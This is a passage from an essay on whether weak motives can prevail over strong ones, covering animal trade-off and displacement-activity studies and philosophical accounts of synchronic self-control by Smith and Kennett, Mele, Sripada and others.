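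There is good evidence of gradual effects in rats. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, by the philosophers Brown and Birch (2025), describes an experiment by Balaskó and Cabanac in which thirsty rats went through a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The researchers varied the tunnel's temperature and the drink's sweetness. The rats drank a little more with each increase in warmth or sweetness, and the researchers could predict how much they would drink at untested combinations. Sweetness affected how much the rats drank at every temperature. Brown and Birch contrast this with much earlier studies of how electric shocks affect eating, in which one motive seemed to stop having any effect.

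In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, bees chose between feeders, some of which were painfully hot by human standards. They overwhelmingly preferred the cool feeder when the sugar was equally strong in both, and most went to the hot one when its sugar was much stronger. At intermediate differences, some bees went to each. As with Andreoni and Miller's students, each bee could have a sharp threshold even though the average changed gradually.

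Shore crabs provide a clearer example of a threshold. Barr and Elwood gave them shocks as they entered a dark shelter, where they normally hide from the light. *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* reports that crabs usually ran when shocked, almost as often at 6 volts as at 12. But only crabs that had received 12 volts came back out into the light, and Elwood counts six of them. The weaker shock was unpleasant enough to make crabs run but never enough to make them leave the shelter. In later trials, however, crabs that had received either shock entered the shelter less readily, especially after 12 volts.

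One result fits neither pattern neatly. Magee and Elwood raised the voltage in hermit crabs' shells one volt at a time, up to 25 volts. With no added smell in the water, 95 per cent of the crabs left their shells, compared with 80 per cent with the smell of a harmless animal and 41 per cent with the smell of a predator. But the crabs that left despite the predator's smell did so at about the same voltage as the others. If the smell had added the same amount to every crab's motivation to stay, those crabs should have tended to leave at higher voltages. Perhaps it kept some crabs in their shells at any voltage the researchers used and hardly affected the rest. The 25-volt limit may also have hidden part of the difference, since we don't know what voltage would have driven out the crabs that stayed.

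### Do trade-offs show that animals feel pain?

Elwood wanted to know whether crabs feel pain or merely respond by reflex, not whether weak drives can win. A reflex should be the same whatever else the animal wants, so if a crab tolerates more shock to keep a better shell, something more than a reflex is involved. Elwood and Appel suggest that we may infer pain when an animal trades off its response to harm against its other needs, remembers the experience, and avoids the situation in future. Elwood adds that such results are consistent with pain but do not prove it.

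The main objection is that an animal could make trade-offs without feeling anything. The usual example is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny nematode with 302 neurons. As Brown and Birch explain, these worms will cross a harmful barrier of copper or fructose to reach an odour that usually means food. They are more likely to cross when the odour is stronger, when the barrier is weaker, or when they have not eaten for a few hours. In some cases, this takes only three neurons, two to detect the odour and the barrier and a third to combine their signals.

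Björn Brembs argues that a single inhibitory synapse, through which one neuron suppresses another, explains the worm's apparent weighing of hunger against the danger of drying out. He expects biologists to find the same in other animals. When a male fruit fly courts, for example, rising dopamine gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats, so he keeps courting despite danger without weighing anything up. *Designing Brains for Pain* makes a similar point about complex behaviour in general, since flies can perform the courtship ritual even without their heads.

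Brown and Birch accept that trade-offs alone are weak evidence of feeling, but think some kinds are stronger evidence than others. A hermit crab takes account of a shell's size, weight, fit and colour, and of nearby predators, and relies partly on memory. The bumblebees had to choose where to land before they felt the heat or tasted the sugar. Brown and Birch conclude that the trade-offs of rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees provide some evidence of feeling, though far from conclusive, but that nematodes' trade-offs have none of the relevant features.

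We can learn from how a worm settles a conflict whether or not it feels anything. In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop amplifies the warning signal from the barrier, and hunger suppresses that loop. A hungry worm therefore crosses partly because the warning has become weaker, not because the attraction of food has overcome a warning that is still stronger. An observer would see only that a worm turned back in the morning and crossed in the afternoon. Brembs's account of the fly is similar. In both animals, one drive prevails by changing the strength of the other before the conflict is settled, which the low-influence picture allows.

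### Preening in the middle of a conflict

Sometimes an animal in conflict does something that serves neither drive. A tern frightened on its nest may preen instead of settling on its eggs or flying away. A male stickleback whose courtship is going badly may start fanning water with his fins, as he would to bring oxygen to eggs. In 1940 Niko Tinbergen and Adriaan Kortlandt independently drew attention to such behaviour, which ethologists call displacement activity. It looks like a serious problem for the low-influence picture, because the tern has strong motives to protect its eggs and to save itself, yet it acts on what seems to be a trivial motive to tidy its feathers.

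Tinbergen suggested that a drive that can't produce its own behaviour finds an outlet in some other activity. Ethologists who studied terns in the 1950s proposed the disinhibition hypothesis instead. They thought that the drives to brood and to flee each normally suppress preening, but that when the two are about equally strong, they suppress each other and no longer hold back preening. The bird then preens if it has at least some motivation to do so.

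Several observations support this. Terns seldom preen while brooding intensively, and their ordinary preening on the nest happens mostly when their drive to brood is weak. Displacement preening occurs when two drives conflict, such as brooding and escape during an alarm at the nest, or aggression and escape during a quarrel with a neighbour. It is much less likely when one drive is far stronger than the other.

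The terns also preened more in the rain, both during conflicts and at other times. This makes sense if the bird's own motivation to preen contributes to displacement preening, but it would be hard to explain if all the energy came from the blocked drives. The motivation to preen is usually weak. After bathing, terns make some movements that need only a slight urge to preen, such as shaking the head, and others that need a stronger one. Displacement preening includes an unusually large share of the first kind.

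A tern may start preening even though its drive to preen has not defeated a stronger one. Suppose its drive to brood has a strength of 50, its drive to flee 48, and its drive to preen 3. The danger counts against sitting still, so the bird's total motivation to sit is only 2, and its total motivation to flee is -2. Preening has the highest total, at 3, even though the drive to preen is far weaker than the drive to brood. If the danger recedes and the drive to flee falls to 30, the total for sitting rises to 20 and the tern goes back to its eggs. Its drive to preen is still 3 but no longer influences what it does.

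This is the margin rule with a third option added. With these numbers, neither drive opposes preening once the two have cancelled out, which is roughly the disinhibition hypothesis. To avoid Reid's circle, we have to judge the strength of the two drives from something other than the preening, such as how close the danger is and how persistently the bird has been sitting.

One objection to the disinhibition hypothesis is that terns generally preened more often and more intensely when both conflicting drives were strong, as we would expect if blocked energy were spilling over. Defenders of disinhibition replied that two strong drives are more likely than two weak ones to be nearly equal, but a later review found some of the assumptions behind this reply arbitrary. The review also pointed out that animals show displacement activities when they are tense but have no conflict to resolve. Other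 researchers noticed that grooming and preening are closely connected with the brain's mechanisms for calming down and falling asleep, so an animal might groom just because it is agitated.

None of these explanations implies that a weak drive can defeat a strong one. If energy from the blocked drives spills over into preening, the strong drives cause the preening and the weak one hardly matters. If preening helps a bird calm down, the motive behind it may not be weak. Under the disinhibition hypothesis, a weak drive does control the tern's behaviour, but only while the two strong drives inhibit each other.

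## Can a person resist what they most want to do at that moment?

In Miller's model, a rat turns back at the point in the alley where its fear becomes stronger than its hunger. We don't have to suppose that the rat tries to resist its hunger, but people do seem to try to resist their desires. In Arnold Lobel's children's book *Frog and Toad Together*, two friends can't stop eating cookies, and Frog says they need will power, which he defines as "trying hard not to do something that you really want to do".

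*Frog and Toad Lose Control* (Smith and Kennett, 2004) begins with this scene because Frog seems to describe something impossible. Trying is something we do, and it seems a truism that, of the things we can do, we do what we most want to do. So if Frog tries not to do what he most wants to do, he must want not to do it more than he wants anything else. His desire not to do it would then be both his strongest and not his strongest, which is a contradiction.

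*Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* sets out the puzzle as three claims. For Sally and her pie, they would be:

1. If a person most wants to do something, and believes she is free to do it, she will try to do it if she does anything intentionally.
2. While the dessert cart is at the table, Sally most wants to eat the pie and believes she is free to eat it.
3. While the cart is there, she intentionally refuses the pie.

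If Sally intentionally refuses the pie, she does something intentionally, so claims 1 and 2 imply that she tries to eat it. But she can't be trying to eat the pie while intentionally refusing it. So the three claims can't all be true, although any two of them can be true together.

Sripada presents the difficulty as a dilemma about Sally's motives. If she most wants the pie, nothing can motivate her to resist it. If she most wants to keep to her diet, she will do so without needing willpower.

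The second half of this dilemma reaches its conclusion too quickly. Suppose her desire to keep to the diet has a strength of 7, and her desire for the pie has a strength of 6 but is rising as she looks at it. She would refuse if the waiter asked her now, but she still has good reason to look away before her desire for the pie reaches 8, and looking away may take effort. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* accepts this kind of self-control, arguing that people can control very strong desires but never the strongest.

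The puzzle concerns only synchronic self-control, which means resisting a desire while it is active. Sally could instead ask the waiter before dinner not to bring the cart. This would be diachronic self-control, which means acting in advance against a desire one expects to have. It isn't puzzling, because before dinner her desire to keep to the diet is stronger.

If we keep the ordinary meaning of "self-control", we can't avoid the puzzle by saying that self-control is just planning ahead. Neuroscience News' *New Insights on the Significance of Willpower to Self-Control* describes four experiments in which researchers separated planning ahead from resisting a present temptation, which is hard to do because people typically need willpower to carry out their plans. The researchers found that people ordinarily count only resistance to a present temptation as self-control. They found the same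 with a case based on Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens.

### Three assumptions that conflict

Goschke and Job trace the puzzle to three common assumptions: that people exercise self-control intentionally, that a human being is a unitary agent, and that self-control means overriding the desire that is strongest at the time. They argue that any coherent theory must give up at least one of these.

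If Sally recruits self-control intentionally, something must motivate her. If she is a unitary agent, this motive has to compete with everything else she wants, including the pie. But if self-control overrides her strongest desire, which is for the pie, then her motive for recruiting it is weaker than that desire and should lose before she begins to resist.

This last step relies on something like the Law of Desire, because Sally's weaker motive might otherwise win by chance, although people wouldn't call that willpower.

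If people do not recruit self-control intentionally, Sally's resistance may be something that happens to her. If she is not a unitary agent, only part of her mind may decide whether to resist, as in Sripada's divided mind account. If self-control doesn't override the strongest desire, it may instead change which desire is strongest. Sally would then want the pie most at first, but by the time she refused it, she would want to keep to her diet more.

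A defender of the low-influence picture needs to give up only the assumption about overriding. She can accept that people use self-control intentionally and are unitary agents, as long as she denies that they ever act on the weaker of two conflicting desires.

### Frog, Toad and the lumps of fat

Smith and Kennett distinguish between intrinsic desires, for things we want for their own sake, and extrinsic desires, for the means to those things. Frog and Toad have a strong intrinsic desire to be healthy and a weaker one for immediate pleasure. If they were fully rational about means and ends, their desire to stop eating would be stronger than their desire for another cookie. But the sight and smell of the cookies make the pleasure vivid, while good health seems distant and less vivid, so they most want to keep eating.

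Then they start to see the cookies as lumps of fat and imagine the fat curdling in their stomachs, and this makes them want to stop eating. They did not call up these thoughts in order to resist. They may naturally have such thoughts at such times, or they may have trained themselves to have them. A feeling of shame could have the same effect.

Smith and Kennett give no numbers, but suppose Frog and Toad's desire for health has a strength of 8 and their desire for pleasure 5. With the cookies in front of them, their desire to eat has a strength of 5 and their desire to stop only 3, because they hardly think of their health as at stake. Once they see the cookies as fat, their desire to stop rises to 7, and they stop. The extra 4 comes from their desire for health, which was stronger than their desire for pleasure all along.

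This is compatible with the low-influence picture. Frog and Toad eat while they most want to eat and stop when they most want to stop. The change resembles the reframing of plans that Byrnes describes.

*Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* instead interprets Smith and Kennett as saying that the desire to eat remains stronger but the unappetizing thoughts disable it. On that interpretation, a weaker desire controls what Frog and Toad do. But Smith and Kennett say it would be a contradiction for Frog and Toad to want most to eat and want even more to prevent themselves from eating. It is simpler to suppose that the thoughts change which desire is stronger.

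Smith and Kennett (1997) argue in *Synchronic Self-Control is Always Non-Actional* that people never exercise synchronic self-control by performing an action. Such an action would have to be caused by the person's strongest desire, but at that moment their strongest desire is to give in.

### Does willpower have to be something we do?

Sripada grants that habits and passing thoughts sometimes keep people out of trouble, but denies that this is what people mean by willpower. He imagines listening to Frog's thoughts during Frog's struggle. Frog would probably be telling himself to beat back the urge and push it out of his mind, and would feel that he was making an effort. It would be odd for Frog to tell himself to do something he could not do intentionally.

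It is also unclear why a thought that merely occurs to Frog should feel like an action. People can easily tell daydreaming from adding two large numbers in their heads, so if willpower is passive, we need to know why they mistake it for an action. They also tend to think that a person's choice to use willpower shows what is important to her, which would be strange if she had not chosen anything.

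Another objection is that Frog can't rely on the right thought occurring to him. If he is unlucky, he may think of the cookies as his grandmother's recipe and eat four more. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* argues that someone who depends on such thoughts is not fully choosing the means to her ends.

Smith and Kennett could reply that only the first step needs to be passive. Once Frog sees the cookies as lumps of fat, he most wants to stop, and he can then act intentionally, for example by putting the lid back on the tin or by continuing to picture the fat in case the smell tempts him again. Both would feel like effort, even though he would be acting on his strongest desire. On this account, Frog is right that he is making an effort, but wrong if he thinks it began while he still most wanted to eat.

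This reply explains the feeling of effort, but it still implies that Frog had to wait for the thought to occur to him. We may not be able to tell by introspection whether he did, because the thought and the effort could be less than a second apart.

### Ian tells himself to get up

Alfred Mele thinks Smith and Kennett underestimate what people can do, and he also argues that their own solution is problematic (Mele 1998). His best-known example is Ian, who has finished eating and thinks he ought to get back to work. Ian is enjoying a golf tournament on television, so he decides to watch until the next commercial break, but he is still in his chair after the break. Then he orders himself to get up and paint the shed. He switches off the television, picks up his painter's cap and goes out to the yard.

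Ian cannot watch golf on television and paint the shed at the same time, so his desires to do these things compete directly. But he can tell himself to get up while he watches. His desire to give himself this command competes directly only with a desire not to give it, which may be very weak. He can therefore give the command while still doing what he most wants to do, which is watch golf.

This keeps the Law of Desire as Sripada states it, which allows a person to do other things besides what she most wants to do. Smith and Kennett's truism is stricter, since it requires a person to want whatever she does more than anything else she could do. Mele objects that this can't be true of a woman who is pedalling an exercise bike, reading an email and listening to the radio. She is doing all three intentionally, but she can't want each of them more than the other two.

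It may seem that Ian's desire to stay silent should be as strong as his desire to watch golf, since silence would let him keep watching. Suppose his desire to watch has a strength of 10 and his desire to paint the shed has a strength of 6. If he wanted the means to each end as strongly as the end itself, he would want to stay silent with a strength of 10 and to give the command with a strength of only 6, so he would say nothing.

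Mele accepts that Ian could not give the command in that case. He replies that the desire for a means need not inherit the full strength of the desire it serves, because the strength it inherits depends on what Ian is attending to. Ian is thinking about the golf, not about keeping quiet. When he thinks of giving the command, he may picture how surprised his wife will be to see the freshly painted shed. If his desire to keep quiet inherits a tenth of the strength of his desire to watch, it has a strength of 1. If his desire to give the command inherits half the strength of his desire to paint, it has a strength of 3, and he gives the command.

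The desire to paint itself becomes stronger after Ian gives himself the command. He may be in the habit of obeying his own commands, or the command may turn his attention from the golf to the shed. If it raises the desire to paint from 6 to 11, he gets up and paints. Both before and after the command, he does what he most wants to do at the time.

Mele's account is therefore also compatible with the low-influence picture, although he is open to the possibility that a weaker desire sometimes wins for other reasons. But the example also suggests that weak desires may have more influence than Byrnes's footstool example implied. Giving himself an order takes Ian almost no effort, so a weak desire is enough to make him do it, just as a weak desire is enough to make Byrnes use a stool within reach. Unlike putting one's legs up, though, giving oneself an order can change which desire is stronger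 a moment later.

Mele also considers people who have not yet begun to give in. Fred, for example, is holding a cookie and most wants to eat it, but has not started. Mele argues that Fred has time to tell himself to stop. He compares this to a driver who is about to turn left when a dog runs into his path. The driver most wants to turn and intends to do it at once, but the intention takes time to move his muscles, and he can abandon the turn before it does. Mele thinks a command may work in the same way as the sight of the dog. If it does, Fred's desire not to eat becomes the stronger one in the short interval before he would have taken a bite.

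### Objections to Mele's account

Sripada calls Ian's command an ancillary action, because it accompanies something Ian is doing to satisfy the desire he is trying to resist. He thinks willpower can do more than this. On the ordinary view, he says, it can keep a person from even starting to give in for as long as the temptation lasts, even though the temptation remains the stronger desire. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* argues that Sripada somewhat overstates the limits of Mele's view, since Mele can account for some cases in which a person has not begun to act. But it agrees that the length of the struggle is a problem for Mele. On his account, if Ian's self-control works, painting becomes what Ian most wants to do, so he cannot go on resisting his strongest desire for several minutes.

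This is a problem only if people really resist their strongest desire for minutes at a time. Someone who finds it hard to stay away from a television may instead be giving himself one command after another, each of which keeps his desire to work slightly stronger than his desire to watch.

Altehenger argues in *The Mismatch Problem* (2021) that a serious "mismatch problem" makes Mele's solution less plausible, and that a divided mind account can avoid it. Ian's motives are certainly mismatched, because each motive for a means has to rank differently from the motive for the end it serves. He wants to watch golf more than he wants to paint, but his desire to give a command that serves painting has to be stronger than his desire to keep a silence that serves watching golf.

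The figures for Ian show that a mismatch like this is possible. But to explain self-control in general, Mele's account needs the mismatch to occur fairly reliably when people are tempted, and it is not obvious why it should. We would expect a man absorbed in golf to have trouble picturing his wife's surprise. The account also seems to require that Ian does not think too clearly about what he is doing. If it occurs to him that giving the command will make him miss the last three holes, his desire to stay silent may take on most of the strength of his desire to watch, and he will keep quiet.

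Sripada makes a related objection. Ian gives the command because he attends to some considerations and ignores others, which is also how he ended up staying on the couch. But we normally think people use willpower when they take a broader view than the temptation allows.

This has some merit, but narrow attention can also be useful. A swimmer standing at the edge of a cold lake may do best to count to three and jump without thinking about the temperature again. She may have taken the broader view when she decided to swim, and may now need only to avoid reopening the question.

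Mele has a harder time explaining how Ian comes to think of his wife. If Ian turns his attention to her intentionally, to resist the golf, what motivated him to do so while he most wanted to watch? Mele could say that this was another action that took little effort, but then we could ask the same question about that action. If the thought of his wife simply occurs to him, Ian depends on a passive thought, just as Frog does, and needs some luck to give his command. Mele's account would still differ from Smith and Kennett's, because Ian gives the command intentionally while he most wants to watch.

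Many of these objections appeal to common sense or to how self-control feels. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* doubts that such appeals can decide between the theories. It says philosophers judge these theories by whether they are logically consistent and fit everyday experience, and that several rival theories can pass both tests about equally well. It proposes that a theory should also be consistent with scientific findings about how minds work.

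### Could the two desires be equally strong?

In *Equal Desires and Self-Control*, Daniel Coren proposes that a person who uses self-control may be choosing between equally strong desires. Two desires may be tied for strongest, as two runners may share the fastest time in a race. Coren points out that the standard solutions instead assume a person's strongest desire must be stronger than all her others.

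Suppose Sally's desires to eat the pie and to keep to her diet both have a strength of 7, and she has no stronger desire. In one sense she most wants to eat the pie, because there is nothing she wants more. In the same sense, she most wants to keep to her diet. If she refuses the pie, she resists one thing she most wants to do by doing another.

The Law of Desire needs a small change to allow for this. If it required a person to do whatever she most wanted, Sally would have to eat the pie and also refuse it. It should require only that a person act on one of the desires tied for strongest.

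*Equal Desires and Self-Control* uses Buridan's Principle, from computer science, to support the possibility of ties. According to this principle, no device can be certain of choosing between two options within a fixed time if its choice depends on something that varies continuously. The name recalls the story of an ass that starves because it stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay. If the ass's starting point moves smoothly from one bale to the other, its position a minute later should also change smoothly, without jumping from the left bale to the right. From some starting points, then, it will still be between the bales after a minute. The same is true for any time limit.

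Coren concludes that ties between desires are possible whenever we try to decide. But they could still be rare, since only a narrow range of starting points leaves the ass undecided for long. Sally's desires would also have to stay tied while she was deciding, and seeing the pie or remembering how her clothes fitted could easily break the tie.

Ties would be less fragile if Gert is right that we may need two values to describe how strongly a desire motivates. As in Ruth's case, neither desire would be stronger, and a slight change in one would not settle the choice.

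The low-influence picture can accept ties, because in a tie no weaker desire defeats a stronger one. It is also easy to see why Coren thinks his proposal could support the other solutions, since a passing thought or a muttered command doesn't have to do much to break a tie.

But the proposal does not explain what people seem to achieve by willpower. If Sally refuses the pie without any extra motive, something other than the strength of her desires has decided the outcome. If it was chance, she deserves no credit, and if it was a deliberate effort, we still need to know what moved her to make it. Sripada's Sally also wants the pie more than she wants to keep to her diet, so an account of ties does not apply to her.

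### Two senses of "most want"

A more radical suggestion is that "most wants" has two senses in the puzzle. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes these senses for a different purpose. In the behavioural sense, a person wants something if she is disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get it. In the other sense, she wants it if she is genuinely attracted to it. A man who drives to the dentist in heavy rain wants to go in the behavioural sense, but he may find nothing attractive about the visit.

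Heathwood considers the theory that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. One of his problem cases is a smoker who resolves to quit and has intense cravings almost constantly for a month. All day, every day, he also wants not to smoke, and he acts on this desire. If he most wanted not to smoke, he got what he most wanted at every moment, so the theory seems to imply that he had a good month. But he would say that the month was very hard and that he never wanted to repeat it. Heathwood answers that only desires in the sense of genuine attraction matter to how well a life goes.

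A recent proposal applies the same distinction to self-control. Sally may be most attracted to the pie but more strongly disposed to keep to her diet. The claim that she most wants the pie is then true if it is about attraction, and the Law of Desire may be true if it is about behavioural desires. The three claims that seemed inconsistent can all be true, because "most wants" has different meanings in the first and second.

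This fits the low-influence picture very well. The desire that wins is the stronger one in the behavioural sense, which is close to what motivational strength means. A desire can also be weak in another way, because someone may find a thing only slightly appealing but be strongly motivated to get it, as the man is with his dental appointment.

However, we still need evidence about which behavioural desire was stronger. In another of Heathwood's cases, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five workers. Heathwood concludes that the person most wanted to do this, because he did it voluntarily and was free to do otherwise. Reid would have objected that this judges a motive's strength by whether it prevails. In Sally's case, what she pays for pie and for lighter salads on other days would therefore be better evidence.

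The distinction also bears on how long people can resist. Heathwood describes two friends who both secretly and badly want the last slice of pizza. One pretends to be full so the other can have it. He craves the slice for the rest of the evening, but he would not change his choice if he could. Perhaps the slice attracted him most, but he was always more strongly motivated to leave it to his friend. That is at least as plausible as saying that he resisted his strongest desire for hours, which an observer might conclude after asking him what he wanted.

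Sripada would not be satisfied with this, because when he calls a temptation a person's strongest desire, he means its power to cause action, not how appealing its object is. A craving, however long it lasts, is therefore not enough to show that somebody has resisted a desire that is stronger in this sense, although the distinction doesn't rule out that people do.

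## Can a separate power of will let the weaker desire win?

William James put the override picture into symbols in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). P is a propensity, such as the desire to stay in a warm bed, I is an ideal impulse, such as the thought that one ought to get up, and E is effort:

I < P

I + E > P

The ideal impulse alone is weaker than the propensity, but with effort added it is stronger. If the propensity has a strength of 7 and the ideal impulse has a strength of 4, any effort above 3 gets the person out of bed. James said the effort does not seem to be part of the ideal impulse, and we seem able to make as much or as little effort as we please.

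The formula does not specify what moves a person to make the effort. If the ideal impulse does, we need to know how it can do so while the propensity is stronger. Someone who accepts the low-influence picture may also ask why we should keep E separate from I. If we count them together, the motive for getting up was the stronger one. Sripada tries to answer both questions with the divided mind account.

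### Mike and the Labrador

A Labrador bit Mike when he was a child, and he has been afraid of dogs ever since. One evening he is sitting on his boss's sofa, hoping to persuade her to let him lead a new project, when a large Labrador walks in and starts pawing at his legs. He wants most of all to run out of the room, but he judges that this would make a scene and harm his relationship with his boss, so he makes himself stay. The dog keeps pawing for several minutes. Mike still wants most of all to run, but he keeps making himself stay until his boss notices his discomfort and takes the dog away.

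Sripada calls this full-blooded willpower. Mike resists intentionally, whereas Frog had to wait for an unappetizing thought. Mike also never starts running, while Ian was already watching golf when he ordered himself to stop.

Several kinds of mental act count as willpower on this account. Some change how a person sees the temptation; for example, a gambler may weaken his desire to enter a casino by thinking of it as a dingy, smoky dungeon. Others stop a desire from producing an action without changing the desire itself, as when someone with a bad itch keeps his hand still. In one common test of willpower, people hold an arm in very cold water for as long as they can. Sripada thinks they do this mainly by blocking the urge to pull the arm out, though they may also imagine that they are enjoying a frosty day.

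The two pictures differ only on whether willpower can block a desire without weakening it. Suppose Mike's desire to flee has a strength of 7 and his desire to stay has a strength of 5. If willpower reduces the desire to flee to 4, he stays because he wants to stay more. If the desire to flee remains at 7 and he stays because willpower keeps it from moving his legs, a weaker desire has defeated a stronger one. Sripada argues that a desire can keep its full strength while something blocks it, just as a vase is still fragile when wrapped in packing foam.

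### Two motivational systems

On the divided mind account, people have two systems that produce desires to act. The deliberative system weighs reasons and judges what to do, all things considered. The emotional system includes fear, anger, hunger, thirst and cravings. Its desires arise automatically and often persist after the person has judged them unwarranted. Mike can't stop being afraid by reminding himself that the dog is friendly.

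The central claim is that only motives in the deliberative system count for or against starting an act of willpower. Suppose Mike's deliberative system also contains a desire of strength 2 to avoid the strain of resisting. He then has 5 units of motivation to use willpower and 2 against, so he uses it. If his fear counted too, he would have 9 units against and would run.

Emotional desires can still affect willpower in other ways, as three of Sripada's examples show. Jill usually resists salty snacks in the late afternoon, but on a day when she has missed breakfast and lunch, she tries to resist and fails. Mack sees a Labrador in the street and bolts before it occurs to him to resist. Jack knows from experience that he will struggle against his desire for pie and then give in, so he eats it without trying to resist. His motive for not using willpower is his desire to avoid effort and distress,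 which belongs to the deliberative system. The craving affects his decision only by leading him to expect a struggle.

Jack's case also shows why the central claim is hard to test. Strong cravings usually take more effort to resist than mild ones. Suppose Jack's desire to refuse the pie has a strength of 5, and his aversion to the expected struggle has a strength of 2 when the craving is mild and 6 when it is fierce. He will resist only the mild craving. We would expect much the same if the craving itself counted against starting to resist. To tell the difference, we would need people who misjudge how hard resisting will be, such as a new dieter who has a fierce craving but expects no trouble from it.

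In *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, Mele (2013) doubts that the two systems are so separate. A smoker may want a cigarette less when someone points out a no-smoking sign, because he does not want to offend. If one desire can weaken another, a smoker's craving could presumably weaken his desire to give up smoking, and with it any desire to use willpower. But Mele does not think this refutes the override picture, because the weakened desire to give up might still be strong enough to start an act of willpower.

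Another worry is that if only part of Mike's mind starts the willpower, Mike himself may not be the one who resists. Sripada compares this with a selfish man who forgets his wife's birthday. Only one part of his mind failed to supply the date, but we still blame him because his forgetting reflects what he cares about. Mike's willpower likewise reflects what Mike cares about.

### The forklift and the pill

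Dividing the mind into two systems does not by itself explain how a weaker desire can win. Desires from both systems still compete to control what Mike does, and the Law of Desire seems to imply that the stronger one will win.

Sripada replies that desires can compete in two ways. In a motivational contest, the result depends only on how powerful each desire is. In a regulation-mediated contest, one desire sets off a process that regulates the other, and the result depends on how well that process works. He borrows an analogy from Randolph Clarke, in which two air jets blow at a ping-pong ball from opposite sides. On a level table the ball moves away from the stronger jet, but if the table slopes steeply enough towards that jet, the ball rolls towards it. The slope helps the weaker jet without being a jet itself, and regulation is supposed to help the weaker desire in the same way.

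A defender of the Law of Desire could answer that the power to regulate belongs to the desire that triggers it. Mike's desire to stay would then be the stronger after all. Sripada compares this to crediting a forklift driver's desire with the power to lift a heavy load. The driver's desire makes him press a button, and the forklift lifts the load.

He also extends the example in which Sally uses willpower to refuse the pie on Monday. On Tuesday her desires are as strong as before, but someone has slipped her a pill that weakens the brain circuits she uses for regulation. She tries to resist just as she did on Monday, but she eats the pie. If the power to regulate were part of her desire to keep to the diet, we would have to say that she wanted to keep to it less on Tuesday, which seems wrong.

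This is a good reason to keep James's E separate from his I, but it doesn't establish that a weaker desire won on Monday. Suppose Sally's desire for the pie has a strength of 7 and her desire to keep to the diet has a strength of 5. On Monday, regulation might have reduced her desire for the pie to 4, so that she refused it because she then wanted to keep to the diet more. On Tuesday, with the pill, regulation might have reduced it only to 6. Her desire to keep to the diet would be the same on both days, as the example requires, and each time she would act on the stronger desire.

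Sripada rules this out by stipulating that the temptation remains the strongest desire as long as the person resists. The forklift and pill examples help to show that such a case involves no contradiction. Whether real people are ever in this position is an empirical question.

### What happens to the Law of Desire?

Sripada concludes that the Law of Desire holds for motivational contests but not for contests that involve willpower. He says he has restricted the law rather than shown it to be false, although he writes in a note that his account makes it false. The two verdicts are easy to reconcile. The law as usually stated covers everything a person does intentionally, so Mike would be a counterexample. A narrower law about desires that compete without the help of willpower would survive.

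Under the narrower law, the low-influence picture is still right about a great many choices, because the stronger desire wins when nobody uses willpower. Something like the law even applies to the decision to use willpower, as when Mike starts resisting because the deliberative system favours staying.

A desire as slight as Byrnes's wish to put his legs up would therefore get little help from willpower. If Mike's only reason to stay were that he would quite like to hear the end of his boss's story, the strain of resisting would outweigh that reason, and he would not use willpower. The desire that wins in Sripada's examples is the person's strongest practical desire, and it is weak only compared with a very powerful temptation.

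### Evidence from brain scans

Sripada supports his account with research on how people regulate emotions. In several dozen experiments, researchers taught participants ways to reduce fear or disgust, such as giving a picture a different meaning or looking at it as a detached anthropologist might. The participants then viewed pictures that reliably cause these feelings while in a scanner. Before each picture, the researchers cued them either to regulate their feelings or simply to look.

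When people regulated their feelings, they used a network of regions mainly in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Greater activity in this network predicted less activity in regions involved in emotion, such as the amygdala. It also predicted milder reported feelings and lower arousal, as measured by skin responses.

The participants learned only moments beforehand whether to regulate, and they regulated on the right trials. Sripada infers that they did so intentionally. This is good evidence against the view that people can resist a current emotion only when a helpful thought happens to occur to them.

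These studies are not evidence that a weaker desire won, and Sripada does not use them that way. The participants had agreed to follow the instructions, and we have no reason to think they had a stronger desire to go on feeling disgusted. He also acknowledges that the studies measured feelings and arousal, so we have to assume a link between these and the strength of people's desires to act.

### Paul on the fire escape

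Sripada uses exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear until the fear subsides, as evidence that people resist their strongest desire over a long period. He describes Paul, who turned down his dream job because he was too afraid of heights to take the glass lift to the office. Paul spends an hour each week facing heights, while his therapist keeps his distress at about 70 to 80 out of 100. After a dozen sessions, he climbs down the fire escape of a 20-storey building in a safety harness.

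The example is well chosen because the therapist has told Paul not to calm himself. The treatment works only if he feels the fear, so he can't make things easier by imagining he is somewhere else. He has to feel the urge to back away and not act on it. Sripada argues that this urge is Paul's strongest desire throughout, because Paul has avoided heights for years, he reports great distress, and the final exercise is extreme.

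Mele finds these reasons weak. A man who would not ride in a glass lift is now stepping off a roof onto a fire escape, so he has changed a great deal in twelve sessions. His earlier behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what he most wants now.

The distress ratings measure how Paul feels, which may differ from how strongly he is inclined to withdraw. Patients in exposure therapy learn that a racing heart does not mean they are in danger. Someone who has learned this may feel terrible but be less inclined to withdraw. Mele adds that a score above 80 need not be close to the worst fear Paul can imagine, since he could imagine doing the same climb without a harness.

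Mele thinks successful self-control changes which desire is stronger. He considers Paul just after his tenth step down. Paul's motivation to take another step might have a strength of 51, and his motivation not to might have a strength of 49. Or the strengths might be reversed, and Paul takes the step by willpower. His distress and everything else Sripada mentions could be the same in both cases.

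Mele accepts that a weaker desire could win, because the processes leading from desires to actions might be biased in favour of some desires, much as the sloping table favours one of the jets. But he objects that nobody has produced good evidence of this happening for minutes at a time.

It is hard to say what evidence would show that a weaker desire had won. Mele describes a man called Abe who is working in his yard while his friends are at the beach. Abe daydreams about the beach and tells a neighbour that he has wanted to go there more than he has wanted to work the whole time. Then he works for another hour. People can't directly observe how much power a desire has to make them act, so Abe could be wrong about which desire is stronger. He must be judging by something else, perhaps by how intensely he feels the desire.

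People's ratings of their everyday desires are another reason for caution. Mele cites a study by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues in which participants rated some desires as "irresistible". They acted on only 71 per cent of these desires when they made no effort to resist, and successfully resisted 74 per cent when they did make an effort.

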